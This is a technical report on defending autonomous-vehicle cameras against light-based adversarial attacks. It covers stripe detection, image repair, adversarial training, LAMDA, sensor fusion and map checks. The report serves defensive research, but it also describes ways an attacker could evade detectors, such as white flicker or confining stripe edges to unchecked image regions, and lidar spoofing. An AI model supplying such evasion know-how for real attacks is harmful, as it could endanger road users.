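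Stripes change the colour of whole rows at once, while a clean sign usually has fairly even colours from top to bottom. To find stripes, GhostBuster separates colour from brightness and checks whether each pixel's colour values rise or fall from one row to the next. If roughly 85% of the pixels in a row change in the same direction, it counts that row as part of a stripe's edge. It flags the sign when the edge rows add up to more than 10% of the sign's height. It ignores the top and bottom fifths of the picture because some signs have long horizontal borders there.

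On a sign 60 rows high, more than 6 edge rows would trigger the alarm. With the example camera from the earlier sections (a 0.2 ms exposure and 15 µs per row), the soft edge of a single stripe spreads over about 13 rows, so one clear edge in the middle of the sign could be enough to trigger it.

Guo and colleagues compared this method with a small neural network. They trained the network, and set the thresholds of the row method, on clean photographs of signs and on copies with simulated stripes:

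| Method | Attacked signs detected, simulated stripes | Attacked signs detected, road tests | Clean signs flagged, road tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-by-row colour check | 96.6% | 95.9% | 1.5% |
| Neural network | 100% | 73.8% | 0% |

The neural network was perfect on simulated stripes but missed about a quarter of the real ones. Köhler and colleagues also trained their detector on stripes laid over clean video, so it might also be less accurate on real ones. Guo and colleagues chose the row-by-row check for GhostBuster because the check's accuracy barely changed on real images.

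At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% means on average more than one false alarm for every sign that stays in view for three seconds. This matters less than it would for a detector that only warns the driver, because a false alarm just sends a clean sign through the repair step. In the road-test images, repair slightly changed the tint of clean signs, but the classifier still read them all correctly. However, Guo and colleagues also suggest alerting the driver when GhostBuster detects an attack, and the false-alarm rate would be much too high for that without further checks.

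The repair step uses CycleGAN, an image-conversion method that does not need matching pairs of striped and clean pictures. One generator network turns striped signs into clean-looking ones, and a second does the reverse. Two other networks learn to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generators to produce convincing results. Training also penalises the generators when a picture converted one way and then back differs from the original, which makes them less likely to replace the sign with a different one.

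After the repair, the classifier correctly read 70.8% of the real images that it had misread because of the attack. Applied to whole drives past the sign, GhostBuster greatly reduced the errors but rarely removed them all:

- In 5.8% of the drives, the classifier read every frame correctly.
- In 27.4%, it misread less than a tenth of the frames.
- In 52.9%, it misread less than a fifth.

In the remaining 47.1% of drives, the classifier still misread at least a fifth of the frames. A majority vote over several frames might give the right sign in some of these drives, but Guo and colleagues did not report results for one.

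The stripe check took 7.7 ms on average and the repair another 16.7 ms on a computer built for autonomous vehicles, so both fit within the 33.3 ms between frames. If several signs were in view, the computer might have to process them in parallel or skip some frames. Guo and colleagues point out that a sign's meaning does not change, so the car could run the repair only every few frames.

The clean photographs used to make the training data came from the same outdoor site as the road tests, which used only one camera model, so the results don't show how well GhostBuster would work on unfamiliar signs or with other cameras. The row-by-row check would probably transfer better than the repair network, because any rolling shutter records flicker as horizontal bands. The check should still be tested on signs that contain a horizontal bar, such as "no entry".

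Ordinary flickering lamps can also produce stripes and trigger false alarms. Guo and colleagues saw no such stripes on road signs when they surveyed an urban area, but acknowledge that they could occur in rare cases.

GhostBuster was not tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker might use white flicker, which changes brightness more than colour, or keep the edges of the stripes within the top and bottom fifths, which the check does not cover. Either choice would limit the patterns the attacker could use, and it is unclear whether the remaining patterns could still mislead the classifier.

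### When the repaired sign looks right but is wrong

A repair network fills in the parts of a sign hidden by the stripes, using what it learned from other signs. Part of its training rewards images that look like clean signs, even if they show the wrong sign. Training also penalises the network when its output can't be converted back to the original image, which helps preserve the sign's structure. But speed limits of 30 and 80 differ only in part of one digit, and if the attack light has saturated those pixels, the network may restore the wrong number.

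After the repair, the classifier still misclassified 29.2% of the images that the attack had made it misclassify. Guo and colleagues think small remaining distortions are the likely cause, but they don't report which incorrect labels the classifier gave. If the repair network kept producing the same clean-looking but wrong sign, the repair would have removed the evidence of the attack.

A carmaker could reduce this risk by marking every repaired reading as a reconstruction, so the driving software gives it less weight. It could also use repaired readings only when they make the car more cautious, for example by accepting a repaired stop sign but not a repaired sign that raises the speed limit. Both measures are untested, and the second would still let a false stop sign halt the car.

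### Watching for readings that keep changing

Software can also check the classifier's outputs for an attack without examining the stripes. Guo and colleagues used the entropy measure from their road tests as an alarm that goes off when the readings vary too much within a window of 45 frames. They set its threshold using simulated sequences of readings from clean signs. An attack counted as undetected only if the entropy stayed below the threshold in every window.

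The alarm missed 73.3% of targeted attacks at a false-alarm rate below 0.2%, and 55.6% of untargeted attacks at a rate of about 0.2%. A more sensitive threshold caught more attacks but caused far more false alarms. Reducing the share of missed targeted attacks to 30.3% raised the false-alarm rate to 5.3%, while reducing the share of missed untargeted attacks to 27.8% raised it to only 1%.

GhostStripe is designed to produce stable readings, so these results already include an attacker who tries to avoid this kind of alarm. The alarm caught nearly all attacks that lacked timing control. It might therefore work well with a camera that randomly varies when each frame starts, but no published test has combined the two.

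### Checking whether an object makes sense

Stripe detectors do not help against a projected pedestrian or road sign, because the picture may contain no stripes. Nassi and colleagues designed a defence for this case in 2020. Its name, GhostBusters, differs from that of Guo and colleagues' software by one letter. Four small neural networks examine a detected object, each looking at a different property:

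- the light that the object reflects
- whether the object suits its surroundings
- whether its surface looks like that of a real object
- its apparent depth

The software then combines the four results. Nassi and colleagues preferred this to a single network, which might come to rely on one feature.

With the threshold set to give no false alarms in the test, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the projected signs. It reduced the attack's success rate against seven road-sign detectors from 81.2–99.7% to 0.01%. Like Köhler and colleagues' detector, it could still raise false alarms in everyday driving.

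These results apply to projected images, not to stripes on a real sign. A striped stop sign still has the right depth and is in the right place, so only its light and surface could reveal the attack. Nassi and colleagues tested GhostBusters against adversarial machine learning attacks. An attacker who knew about the four checks might also choose a more convincing surface, such as a blank board at the roadside.

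Zimmer and colleagues found that their infrared patterns on signs withstood existing defences, so they developed a detector that divides the image into regions and looks for the pattern. Its F1 score, which falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms, was as high as 99%.

*Connecting the Dots* (2020) compares an object with the other objects, the background and the scene around it to detect adversarial perturbations, calculated changes to an image that mislead a detector. A boat in the middle of a motorway would look suspicious. But a stop sign and a "priority road" sign can both stand at a junction, so the surroundings may not reveal that an attacker has changed one into the other.

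*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which detects attacks by checking whether an object's class fits the way it moves over several frames. Man and colleagues point out that detection and tracking systems traditionally predict class and movement independently, so an attack that changes one does not necessarily change the other. When the team showed misleading patterns on screens or projected them in real-world experiments, PercepGuard detected 96% of the attacks on average.

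A motion check could keep a car from mistaking a pedestrian for another vehicle, but it cannot tell one road sign from another. All road signs stand still, so their images move and grow in the same way as the car approaches. A motion check cannot distinguish the colours of a traffic light for the same reason. It also cannot examine an object that an attack has hidden from the start, because the car has no record of the object's movement.

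*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) validates an object using its estimated components. In tests, adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on object tracking. This makes an attack harder, but an attacker would not necessarily need a lamp 30 times as bright, because a light's effect also depends on its colour, its timing and the scene. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combines several kinds of reasoning to detect misclassified objects, and is designed to do this fast enough for a moving car. Like the other checks on context and motion, it would be most useful when an attack makes an object look like something that does not belong in the scene or could not move that way.

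## Training the recognition model on attacked images

A carmaker could retrain the recogniser to read striped or tinted signs correctly, instead of using software to detect and repair stripes in the image first. Adversarial training does this by adding attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, such as a stop sign with coloured bands across it, labelled as a stop sign. The defence needs no new hardware and no extra computing time in the car. In experiments with laser beams, shadows and projections, it made attacks less successful. However, when researchers redesigned beams and shadows for the retrained model, the attacks still worked on more than half of the images.

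### Finding the worst pattern for each image

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss that measures how wrong its answers are. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For a stop sign, the loss is 0.1 if the model gives "stop" a probability of 90%, and 3.0 if it gives 5%.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over clean images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss after a simulated attacker has made each image as hard as possible:

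minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over a in A of L( f_θ( C(x, a) ), y ) ]

Here x is a clean image and y is its correct label. The light pattern a belongs to A, the set of all patterns the simulated attacker may use. C(x, a) is the image the camera would record under that pattern, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and L is the loss.

The inner part of the formula (max) searches for the pattern that most misleads the current model. The outer part (minimise) then changes the weights slightly so that the model does better on the attacked image. The two steps alternate many times, because a model with new weights may be vulnerable to different patterns.

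For a stripe attack, C is the image model from the start of the report, with a cap at the pixel's maximum value:

C(x, a) = min( ambient image + attack-light image × g(v), maximum )

### What the permitted set contains

The engineer has to decide what the simulated attacker can do, and the answer depends on the type of light.

For stripes, the set covers the position, width, colour and brightness of the bands. On the example camera, a sign 60 rows high has room for about five bands. If the red, green and blue lamps can each be only on or off, a band can have eight colours, counting all three lamps off as one. Five bands then give 8⁵ = 32,768 patterns, before any change in position or brightness.

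*Adversarial Laser Beam* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a beam across the image by its colour, angle, position, width and intensity, and limits the width to a tenth of the image. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a shadow by the corners of a polygon and a number for its darkness. A projector can draw much more varied patterns, but it can only add light, so the colours it can produce depend on the sign's own colours and the daylight on it.

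The set of attack patterns used in training must be large enough to include those a real attacker could use, but if it is too large, the model may fail to learn at all. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained sign classifiers on images in which every pixel could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. The models misread more than 90% of clean signs.

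Stripes also cannot make a classifier mistake every sign for every other sign. In a stationary test, Guo and colleagues made their classifier label an 80 km/h limit as 30 km/h in 99.9% of frames, but they could not make it output arbitrary classes. A carmaker could therefore focus training on the dangerous errors that stripes can cause.

### Why training on small pixel changes may not help

Much research on adversarial training assumes that the attacker can change every pixel independently, but only by a small amount, such as 8 out of 255. This has little in common with a light-based attack, in which a stripe changes whole rows together by a large amount. If a lamp would add 200 units to a pixel during a full exposure, a band with g = 0.25 adds 50, about six times the 8-unit limit.

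Wu and colleagues simulated stickers on 40 images of stop signs to test whether training a model against small pixel changes also protects it against stickers. Most of the models trained this way were at best marginally more accurate than the original, and even the best classified fewer than half of the signs correctly under stronger attacks. The same models resisted small pixel changes much better, which suggests that the training had used the wrong kind of attack. When they trained on images containing rectangles with adversarial contents instead, the models became much more robust to stickers.

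A projector experiment gave a different result. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, projected patterns onto a real stop sign and filmed it indoors with a phone. They then retrained two small classifiers on images with altered pixels but no projections. One classifier had learned German signs from the GTSRB dataset, and the other American signs from LISA. The table shows how often the classifiers failed to recognise the stop sign in the filmed frames.

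| Light on the sign | German-sign classifier, before → after | American-sign classifier, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 99.96% → 20.23% | 100% → 0.06% |
| 180 lux | 90.53% → 23.57% | 99.95% → 0.88% |
| 300 lux | 56.51% → 48.18% | 99.81% → 0.00% |
| 440 lux | 56.34% → 40.24% | 98.44% → 0.59% |
| 600 lux | 12.79% → 10.91% | 69.05% → 0.04% |

So training on pixel changes can sometimes protect against light-based attacks. One possible reason is that Lovisotto and colleagues allowed larger changes than Wu and colleagues did in their standard training. The limit in Lovisotto's training was 0.2, which equals 51 out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

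But the American-sign results may overstate the benefit of retraining. Every frame showed a stop sign, so a model that tended to label strange-looking images as stop signs would also have scored well. Lovisotto and colleagues also designed the projections for the original classifiers and did not redesign them for the retrained ones. They acknowledge that they did not test an adaptive attacker.

### How to retrain a recogniser

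A carmaker that wanted to train against light attacks could proceed as follows:

1. Measure how its own camera responds to attack light, including the row readout time, the range of exposures, the colour response and the point at which pixels saturate.
2. Use this camera model to add light patterns to labelled images, searching for the patterns that mislead the current recogniser most.
3. Mix the attacked images with clean ones. Duan and colleagues, for example, added a beam to each training image with a probability of 50%.
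4. Retrain the recogniser, repeating the search as its weights change.
5. Test it on clean images and on real attacks filmed with the vehicle's camera, using signs and places that did not appear in training.

The search in step 2 takes a lot of computation. Duan and colleagues needed an average of 834 queries to the original classifier to find a beam that worked. At that rate, a training set of 40,000 signs would need about 33 million queries in every pass through the data. After retraining, the average rose to 2,576 queries, which would mean about 103 million per pass.

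Duan and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues therefore skipped the search and trained on random beams or shadows. This replaces the maximum in the objective with an average, so the model rarely trains on the patterns an attacker would choose. If 5% of the permitted patterns mislead the model on a given image, a random draw has a 5% chance of being one of them. Neither team tested the compromise of drawing ten patterns and training on the hardest, which would raise the chance to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

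### Simulated or recorded images

Simulation can produce as many labelled images of attacks as needed. It is also the only practical way to search for the worst pattern during training, because engineers can't film a new attack every time the weights change. Guo and colleagues' image model needs only two photographs of a sign, one in ordinary light and one with the attack light fully on. Subtracting the first from the second isolates the attack light, and software can then calculate the attacked image for any stripe pattern.

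The subtraction is accurate only for raw sensor values. The image signal processor later applies a tone curve that brightens dark areas, and after that the separate values for the scene and the lamp no longer sum to the value for both together. Suppose the scene and the lamp each give a raw value of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A common tone curve (raising the value to the power 1/2.2) converts their sum, 0.2, to 0.48. Applying the curve to each image first and then adding them would give 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70, which is much too bright. Duan and colleagues added their simulated beams to ordinary processed photographs, so a real beam of the same strength could look different from the simulated one.

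Recorded attacks include the effects of the tone curve, noise reduction, white balance and other adjustments that a simulation may miss, but they take much longer to collect than simulated ones. Covering the 43 classes in GTSRB at four exposures, five distances and five levels of daylight would take 4,300 recordings, even with only one light pattern for each combination. A new camera or a change to the image processing could make many of these recordings outdated.

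A sensible compromise is to train mostly on simulated images, check the simulation against a smaller set of real recordings, and keep other recordings for the final test. That test has to use real images because a network can perform much worse on them than on simulated ones, as Guo and colleagues' stripe-detecting network did.

### How much retraining reduced attack success

The next table lists the published tests of adversarial training and of the simpler version with random patterns. "Attack success" is the share of images or frames that the model misread, and "clean accuracy" is the share of unattacked images that it read correctly. Zimmer and colleagues' results are from 2025, and the others are from 2020 to 2022.

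| Study and test | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, simulated beams on everyday objects | 95.1% → 77.2% | 78.19% → 78.40% |
| Zhong and colleagues, simulated shadows on American signs | 98.3% → 59.1% | 99.63% → 99.56% |
| Zhong and colleagues, simulated shadows on German signs | 90.5% → 74.4% | 99.00% → 98.91% |
| Lovisotto and colleagues, filmed projections, American-sign classifier at 120 lux | 100% → 0.1% | 95.90% → 95.55% |
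| Lovisotto and colleagues, filmed projections, German-sign classifier at 120 lux | 99.96% → 20.2% | 98.47% → 98.08% |
| Zimmer and colleagues, simulated infrared patterns on German signs | 95.2% → 62.9% | 98.76% → 98.67% |

The results differ widely partly because the teams tested their models differently. Duan et al. and Zhong et al. searched for new attacks on the retrained models, so their results better indicate what a determined attacker could achieve, although they simulated the light. Lovisotto et al. projected real light, but used only patterns designed for the models before retraining.

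In Duan and colleagues' experiments, a single fixed yellow beam misled the original classifier on 58.9% of images without any search, so many of the random beams used in training were probably difficult too. After this training, the classifier still misread 77.2% of images when the attacker searched for the best beam. The classifier recognised everyday objects from the ImageNet collection, so these rates may not apply to road signs.

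Zimmer and colleagues also compared adversarial training with smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Smoothing reduced the attack's success to 61.8%, slightly further than adversarial training did, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images by 2.2 percentage points. The adversarial training method they cite (Goodfellow et al., 2015) uses small pixel changes, so training on infrared patterns might work better.

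None of these experiments used rolling-shutter stripes. Guo and colleagues suggested adversarial training as a defence against their GhostStripe attack but did not test it. They expected it to need a lot of data and warned that it might worsen recognition when there is no attack.

Even a partial improvement can help if the car combines readings from several frames. At 120 lux, Lovisotto and colleagues' retrained German-sign classifier missed the stop sign in about a fifth of frames, so a majority vote could still return "stop". But if the errors all occurred within one range of distances, the car could misread the sign throughout that range.

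### What the lost clean accuracy costs

The 0.39-percentage-point loss in accuracy means that the German-sign classifier's error rate on ordinary signs rose from 1.53% to 1.92%, an increase of about a quarter. This matters because most cars will meet far more ordinary signs than attacked ones.

Whether retraining reduces the total number of errors depends on how common attacks are. If p is the share of signs under attack, retraining helps when:

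p × (fall in attack success) > (1 − p) × (loss of clean accuracy)

At 120 lux, retraining lowered the attack success rate on this classifier by 79.7 percentage points, so it would reduce total errors if more than about 0.5% of signs were under attack. At 300 lux, it lowered the rate by only 8.3 points, which raises that threshold to about 4.5%. The real share of signs under attack is presumably much lower than either threshold.

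Errors should not all count equally, because an attacker can choose a dangerous one, such as making the model read a stop sign as "priority road", while many ordinary errors may be harmless. A carmaker should therefore check clean accuracy for each type of sign, since a small average drop could hide a serious one on stop signs. It should also compare the new model with the old one on difficult clean images, such as distant signs at night.

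Training on attacked images does not always lower accuracy on clean ones. Duan and colleagues' classifier gained 0.21 points, and they suggest that the random beams made it less easily confused by other light sources.

### LAMDA: training with descriptions instead of attacks

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) presents LAMDA, a method that tries to avoid the trade-off by training only on clean images. It uses written descriptions to teach a classifier which features define each sign. For example, a stop sign is still a red octagon when a shadow changes many of its pixels.

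Before training, a vision-language model (an AI model that handles both pictures and text) writes one-sentence descriptions of signs in the training set, covering features such as shape, colour and symbols. A second model converts these descriptions and the names of the signs into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The classifier then trains on three losses together:

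L = L_class + λ × L_description + μ × L_name

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises the classifier when its internal representation of an image does not match the description of the correct sign. The third uses the similarity between sign names to teach the classifier how closely the classes are related. MohajerAnsari and colleagues set both λ and μ to 1. They discard the text components after training, so they don't slow the classifier in the car.

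The tests covered four classifier designs on GTSRB and LISA. The light attack imitated sunlight, headlights and reflections, and the other two attacks used shadows and printed stickers. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four designs.

| Test | German signs, ordinary training | German signs, LAMDA | American signs, ordinary training | American signs, LAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.0–99.5% | 99.99% | 98.6–99.3% | 99.1–99.8% |
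| Light | 71.1–75.8% | 75.4–79.4% | 40.8–48.4% | 44.7–55.5% |
| Shadows | 56.7–71.1% | 65.9–76.3% | 58.4–61.6% | 64.8–70.3% |
| Stickers | 50.4–66.9% | 54.8–69.1% | 43.6–56.8% | 46.5–64.6% |

LAMDA improved accuracy under every attack for every design on both datasets. The largest gains were 13.2 points against light and 12.5 points against shadows. Accuracy on clean images fell in only one of the eight cases, by 0.23 points. Still, the LAMDA classifiers misread about half of the American signs under the light attack.

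The wording of the descriptions seems to matter. When the team replaced them with irrelevant text, one classifier's accuracy under the shadow attack was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, instead of 12.5 points higher. The results on clean images need independent confirmation, because all four designs reached 99.99% accuracy on the German signs, or about one error in 10,000 images.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared LAMDA with nine other defences, and each of the nine made at least one result worse:

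- Three changed the training: softer labels, added blur or noise, and randomly switching off parts of the network. On American signs, softer labels reduced one design's accuracy under shadows by 37.8 points.
- Four processed the image first, using JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, median filtering or contrast adjustment. JPEG compression helped one design against stickers by 8.7 points, twice as much as LAMDA, but reduced its accuracy under shadows by 11.8 points.
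- Two added randomness when the classifier was in use. One resized and padded the image at random, and the other combined the answers for several noisy copies. The noisy copies reduced one design's clean accuracy on American signs by 71.8 points.

Lovisotto and colleagues found in 2020 that randomly resizing and padding images could backfire. At 600 lux, this defence raised their attack's success rate against the German-sign classifier from 12.8% to 51.4%.

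MohajerAnsari and colleagues left adversarial training out of the comparison because they allowed only clean training images. Their results therefore don't show whether a carmaker would do better with LAMDA or with adversarial training, or whether combining the two would help.

The attacks were also weaker than they could have been, because the team designed them for two other classifiers and used the same images on every model. Zhong and colleagues' shadow attack misled the American-sign classifier it was designed for in 98.3% of cases, while the shadows in the LAMDA tests misled the ordinarily trained models in only about 40%. Zimmer and colleagues measured the same effect with infrared patterns, which succeeded more than 95% of the time on the classifier they were designed for but only 56% to 77% on others. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave attacks designed against LAMDA itself to future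 work.

LAMDA's only physical test used a 35 mph sign with stickers on it, photographed from 0.76 to 4.58 m away. LAMDA raised the number of correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16. The test didn't include a light-based attack, and a car needs to read signs from much farther away.

### Where training reaches its limit

Like a repair network, a retrained model cannot recover a digit hidden by saturated pixels. If saturation makes a 30 sign and an 80 sign produce the same image, the model has to give the same answer for both, so it can be right at most half the time when the two signs are equally common.

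Adversarial training could make this worse, because it rewards the model for naming the correct sign even when the image no longer shows which sign it is. The model would learn to guess, probably favouring the more common sign. A carmaker could label such images "unreadable" instead, so the car treats the reading as missing. The experiments described above did not test this.

Attacked images of traffic lights may retain more useful information. If an attacker adds green light to a red signal, the colour is unreliable, but the position of the lit lamp may still be visible. Training on such images could teach the model to rely more on position, though this too is untested. It would not help if the attacker's light saturated the whole signal.

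Attackers can also use patterns that are not in the training set. A model trained on stripes or straight beams would not have seen the discs and wedges of Kühr and colleagues' spinning infrared display, and their tests do not show how such a model would perform on them.

Some defences against stickers come with a mathematical guarantee, but it does not extend to light that covers the whole sign. PatchCleanser, for example, hides different parts of the image in turn, so that at least one mask covers the entire sticker. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) improves this method for road signs by training the classifier on images with the same masks. The guarantee applies only if the attacker controls a single connected region of the image. A mask large enough to cover bands or a projection across the whole sign would also hide the sign.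 Zimmer and colleagues add that even a smaller mask can hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another.

An adaptive attacker can also run a new search against the retrained model. Zhong and colleagues' training raised the average number of queries needed for a successful shadow attack from 91 to 850 on American signs and from 127 to 465 on German ones. That would hinder an attacker who had to test each pattern on a passing car, but it would matter much less to one who had a copy of the model and could run the search on a computer beforehand.

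## Checking the camera against other cameras, lidar, radar and maps

A retrained recogniser still depends on the camera's image. A second sensor can provide a reading that the attacker's light has not altered, but this helps only if the driving software uses that reading. In Köhler and colleagues' driving simulation, collisions rose sharply even though the attack did not interfere with the car's other sensors.

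### What each source can confirm

| Source | What it can confirm | What it usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera | Sign meanings, signal colours, objects | Anything, if the same light misleads both cameras |
| Stereo pair (two cameras side by side) | Distance to an object | Distance to surfaces with a repeating pattern |
| Lidar | That an obstacle exists, its distance and shape | The colour of a signal, the number on a sign |
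| Radar | That an obstacle exists, its distance and speed | Fine detail, signs, signal colours |
| Thermal camera | People, animals, warm engines | Signs, objects as warm as their background |
| Map | Permanent signs, the position of signals | A signal's current colour, temporary signs, traffic |

Lidar can show that a pedestrian projected onto the road is only an image, because it measures a flat surface there. It can also detect a real pedestrian whom stripes have hidden from the camera. It is much less useful when an attacker makes the camera read a stop sign as a priority road sign, because the sign is real and its lettering has no depth to measure.

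Lidar is also limited by its resolution. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues attacked a lidar that sent pulses at least 0.25 degrees apart. At that spacing, neighbouring points on a sign 50 m away would be 22 cm apart, so a sign 75 cm wide would get three or four points in each scan line. Newer lidars have finer spacing, but a car still needs a camera or a map to know the speed limit.

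### From several readings to one answer

Sensor fusion combines the outputs of several sensors into one estimate of the scene. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish three designs, which differ in how well one sensor can check another:

- In cascaded fusion, the output of one sensor guides the processing of another. For example, the camera finds a car, and the software then looks for lidar points in that direction. If stripes hide a pedestrian from the camera, software of this kind may never examine the lidar points that show the pedestrian.
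- In feature-level fusion, a neural network merges partly processed data from both sensors and gives a single result. The software has no separate answers to compare unless engineers add them.
- In integrated fusion, which Apollo uses, each sensor produces its own list of objects before the software combines them. This makes it easiest to notice that the sensors disagree.

For a sign or a signal colour, the simplest way to combine separate answers is a vote. Suppose three cameras each misread a sign 10% of the time, independently of one another. A two-of-three vote fails when exactly two cameras are wrong or when all three are:

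3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

This slightly overstates the risk of a wrong result, because if two cameras make different mistakes, all three answers differ and the vote produces no result, which the car can at least detect as a problem.

A vote doesn't suit distances, because no two measurements match exactly. Software usually averages them instead, giving more weight to the more precise sensor:

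combined distance = Σ (xᵢ ÷ σᵢ²) ÷ Σ (1 ÷ σᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is a sensor's reading and σᵢ is its typical error. As an illustration, suppose a car is 20 m ahead and an attacker makes the lidar report 30 m:

| Sensor | Reading | Typical error | Weight (1 ÷ σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (attacked) | 30 m | 0.1 m | 100 |
| Stereo cameras | 21 m | 2 m | 0.25 |
| Radar | 20.3 m | 0.5 m | 4 |

The weighted average is 29.6 m, almost exactly what the attacker wanted. The weights reflect each sensor's precision in normal use, so a normally precise sensor dominates the result even when someone is manipulating it.

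The software therefore has to check for a faulty sensor before it averages the readings. It can divide the difference between two readings by the error expected for that pair, √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Stereo and radar differ by 0.3 times their expected error, while lidar differs from stereo by 4.5 times the expected error and from radar by 19 times. Lidar is in both inconsistent pairs, so the software can exclude it and average the other two readings, which gives 20.3 m. With only two sensors, the software could detect a disagreement but not identify which reading to reject.

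### When all the cameras make the same mistake

The 2.8% figure assumes that the cameras fail independently, but cameras on the same car face the same low sun, rain and dirt, and often run the same software.

Suppose half of each camera's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once. That cause occurs 5% of the time, and the vote then always fails. For each camera to be wrong 10% of the time overall, it must have an error rate of 5.26% in the remaining cases (0.05 ÷ 0.95). The vote's error rate is then:

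0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² − 2 × 0.0526³) = 0.058, or 5.8%

Adding cameras hardly helps, because it cannot bring the error rate below 5%:

| Share of each camera's errors with a common cause | Vote of three cameras | Vote of five cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The attacker's light is the common cause of the cameras' errors. If one lamp misleads all three cameras in 80% of frames, the vote among them fails in at least 80% of frames. A carmaker therefore needs to know how many cameras a single light source can mislead, which depends on what the cameras have in common.

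Cameras with the same sensor model have the same row timing and sensitivity to infrared. Two identical cameras mounted at the same height and triggered together would record a stripe attack as nearly the same bands on the same part of the sign. Starting their frames at different moments would shift the bands in one image relative to the other, but a stereo pair has to capture both images together.

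Cameras that share a recognition model can misclassify similar images in the same way. Using different models helps only partly. Zimmer and colleagues found that a pattern designed for one classifier often misleads others.

Cameras need overlapping fields of view to check each other, but mounting them close together makes it easier to hit several with one beam. Petit and colleagues measured a focused laser beam about 1.5 mm wide at 50 cm, much narrower than their camera's 5 mm lens, so it could blind only one camera at a time. They warn that military dazzlers can produce a beam up to 12 cm wide. Ordinary beams also spread, and one that widens by a thousandth of the distance it travels would be about 5 cm across after 50 m, possibly enough to reach two lenses in the same housing.

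Adding cameras helps less against an attack on the sign itself, because a steady infrared lamp or a projected pattern changes the light that every camera on the car receives from the sign. Extra cameras help only if they respond differently to that light, such as when one has an infrared filter.

### Apollo's telephoto camera and its backup

Cameras may be better able to check one another when an attack uses flickering light. Guo and colleagues designed the GhostStripe attack for a single camera and say it usually doesn't work on cameras with a different focal length, exposure, sensor size or mounting height. They list coordination between several cameras as a possible countermeasure but did not test it.

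A second camera with a different lens would record a different pattern of bands on the same sign. On the illustrative camera from the earlier sections, a sign 50 m away fills 60 rows, enough for about five bands. A wide-angle camera with a quarter of the focal length and the same row timing would record the sign in only 15 rows, enough for about two. The sign would usually also appear at a different height in the image, so the wide-angle camera would record it at a different point in the lamp's cycle.

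A second camera can't catch the first one's errors if the software doesn't use its images. According to Guo and colleagues, Apollo reads traffic lights from its telephoto camera first and keeps a wide-angle camera as a backup. An attacker can therefore concentrate on the telephoto camera. If the software uses the backup only when the telephoto camera gives no answer, the backup won't correct a confident wrong answer.

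A carmaker could run both cameras whenever both can see the signal and compare the results, although this is untested. The wide-angle camera records less detail. In the example above, it would need to be within 12.5 m of the sign to record it in 60 rows, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.9 seconds. At longer range, the car would have to treat the wide-angle camera's failure to read a sign as missing evidence rather than as disagreement with the other camera.

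### Maps as a check on signs

A map is the most independent check on a road sign, because light cannot alter its contents. High-definition (HD) maps store the position and meaning of individual signs. If the camera reads "priority road" where the map has a stop sign, the mismatch is a specific reason to distrust the camera. A map can also expose a sign projected where no real one stands.

Guo and colleagues consider maps a possible countermeasure but list several drawbacks. Building, updating and extending HD maps and labelling every sign take a lot of time and money. Maps may not cover rural or remote areas, and they may miss changes made for roadworks or special events.

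Conflicts between the camera and the map are hardest to resolve when signs are temporary. If a road crew lowers the limit from 80 to 50 km/h, the camera correctly reads 50 while the map still lists 80. During an attack, the car may have the same two values because the camera has misread an 80 sign, so the values alone don't show which source is right.

Ordinary conflicts between the map and the camera would far outnumber attacks. Suppose the map is out of date for 1% of signs and the camera misreads another 1%. A car that passes 100 signs a day would find about two conflicts daily without any attack. A second camera could show whether the unexpected reading comes from one camera only. If two different cameras both read 50, a temporary sign is more likely than a stripe attack, though a projection could still explain it.

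A map check also depends on an accurate vehicle position. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of thermal cameras, notes that earlier research found weaknesses in the satellite positioning that autonomous vehicles use. A false position could make the software compare a sign with the wrong map entry.

Other cars could provide another check by sharing what they detect. GhostStripe can mislead only one approaching vehicle at a time, so a car in another lane might read the sign correctly. In 2015, Petit and colleagues proposed sharing measurements between vehicles, but warned that other vehicles could deliberately send false data.

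### Attacks on lidar

Lidar calculates distance from the timing of its echoes, so an attacker who sends back a pulse like its own can create a false point and choose how far away it appears by changing the delay. Petit and colleagues showed this in a laboratory with equipment costing less than 60 dollars. Their lidar faced a wall 1 m away, and they made copies of the wall appear at 40, 50 and 70 m.

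This worked because the lidar could not distinguish its own echoes from someone else's pulses. Its object tracker could not follow one false wall steadily and registered it as three different objects in less than half a second. Software might have used this inconsistency as a warning, but the lidar still classified the walls as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars.

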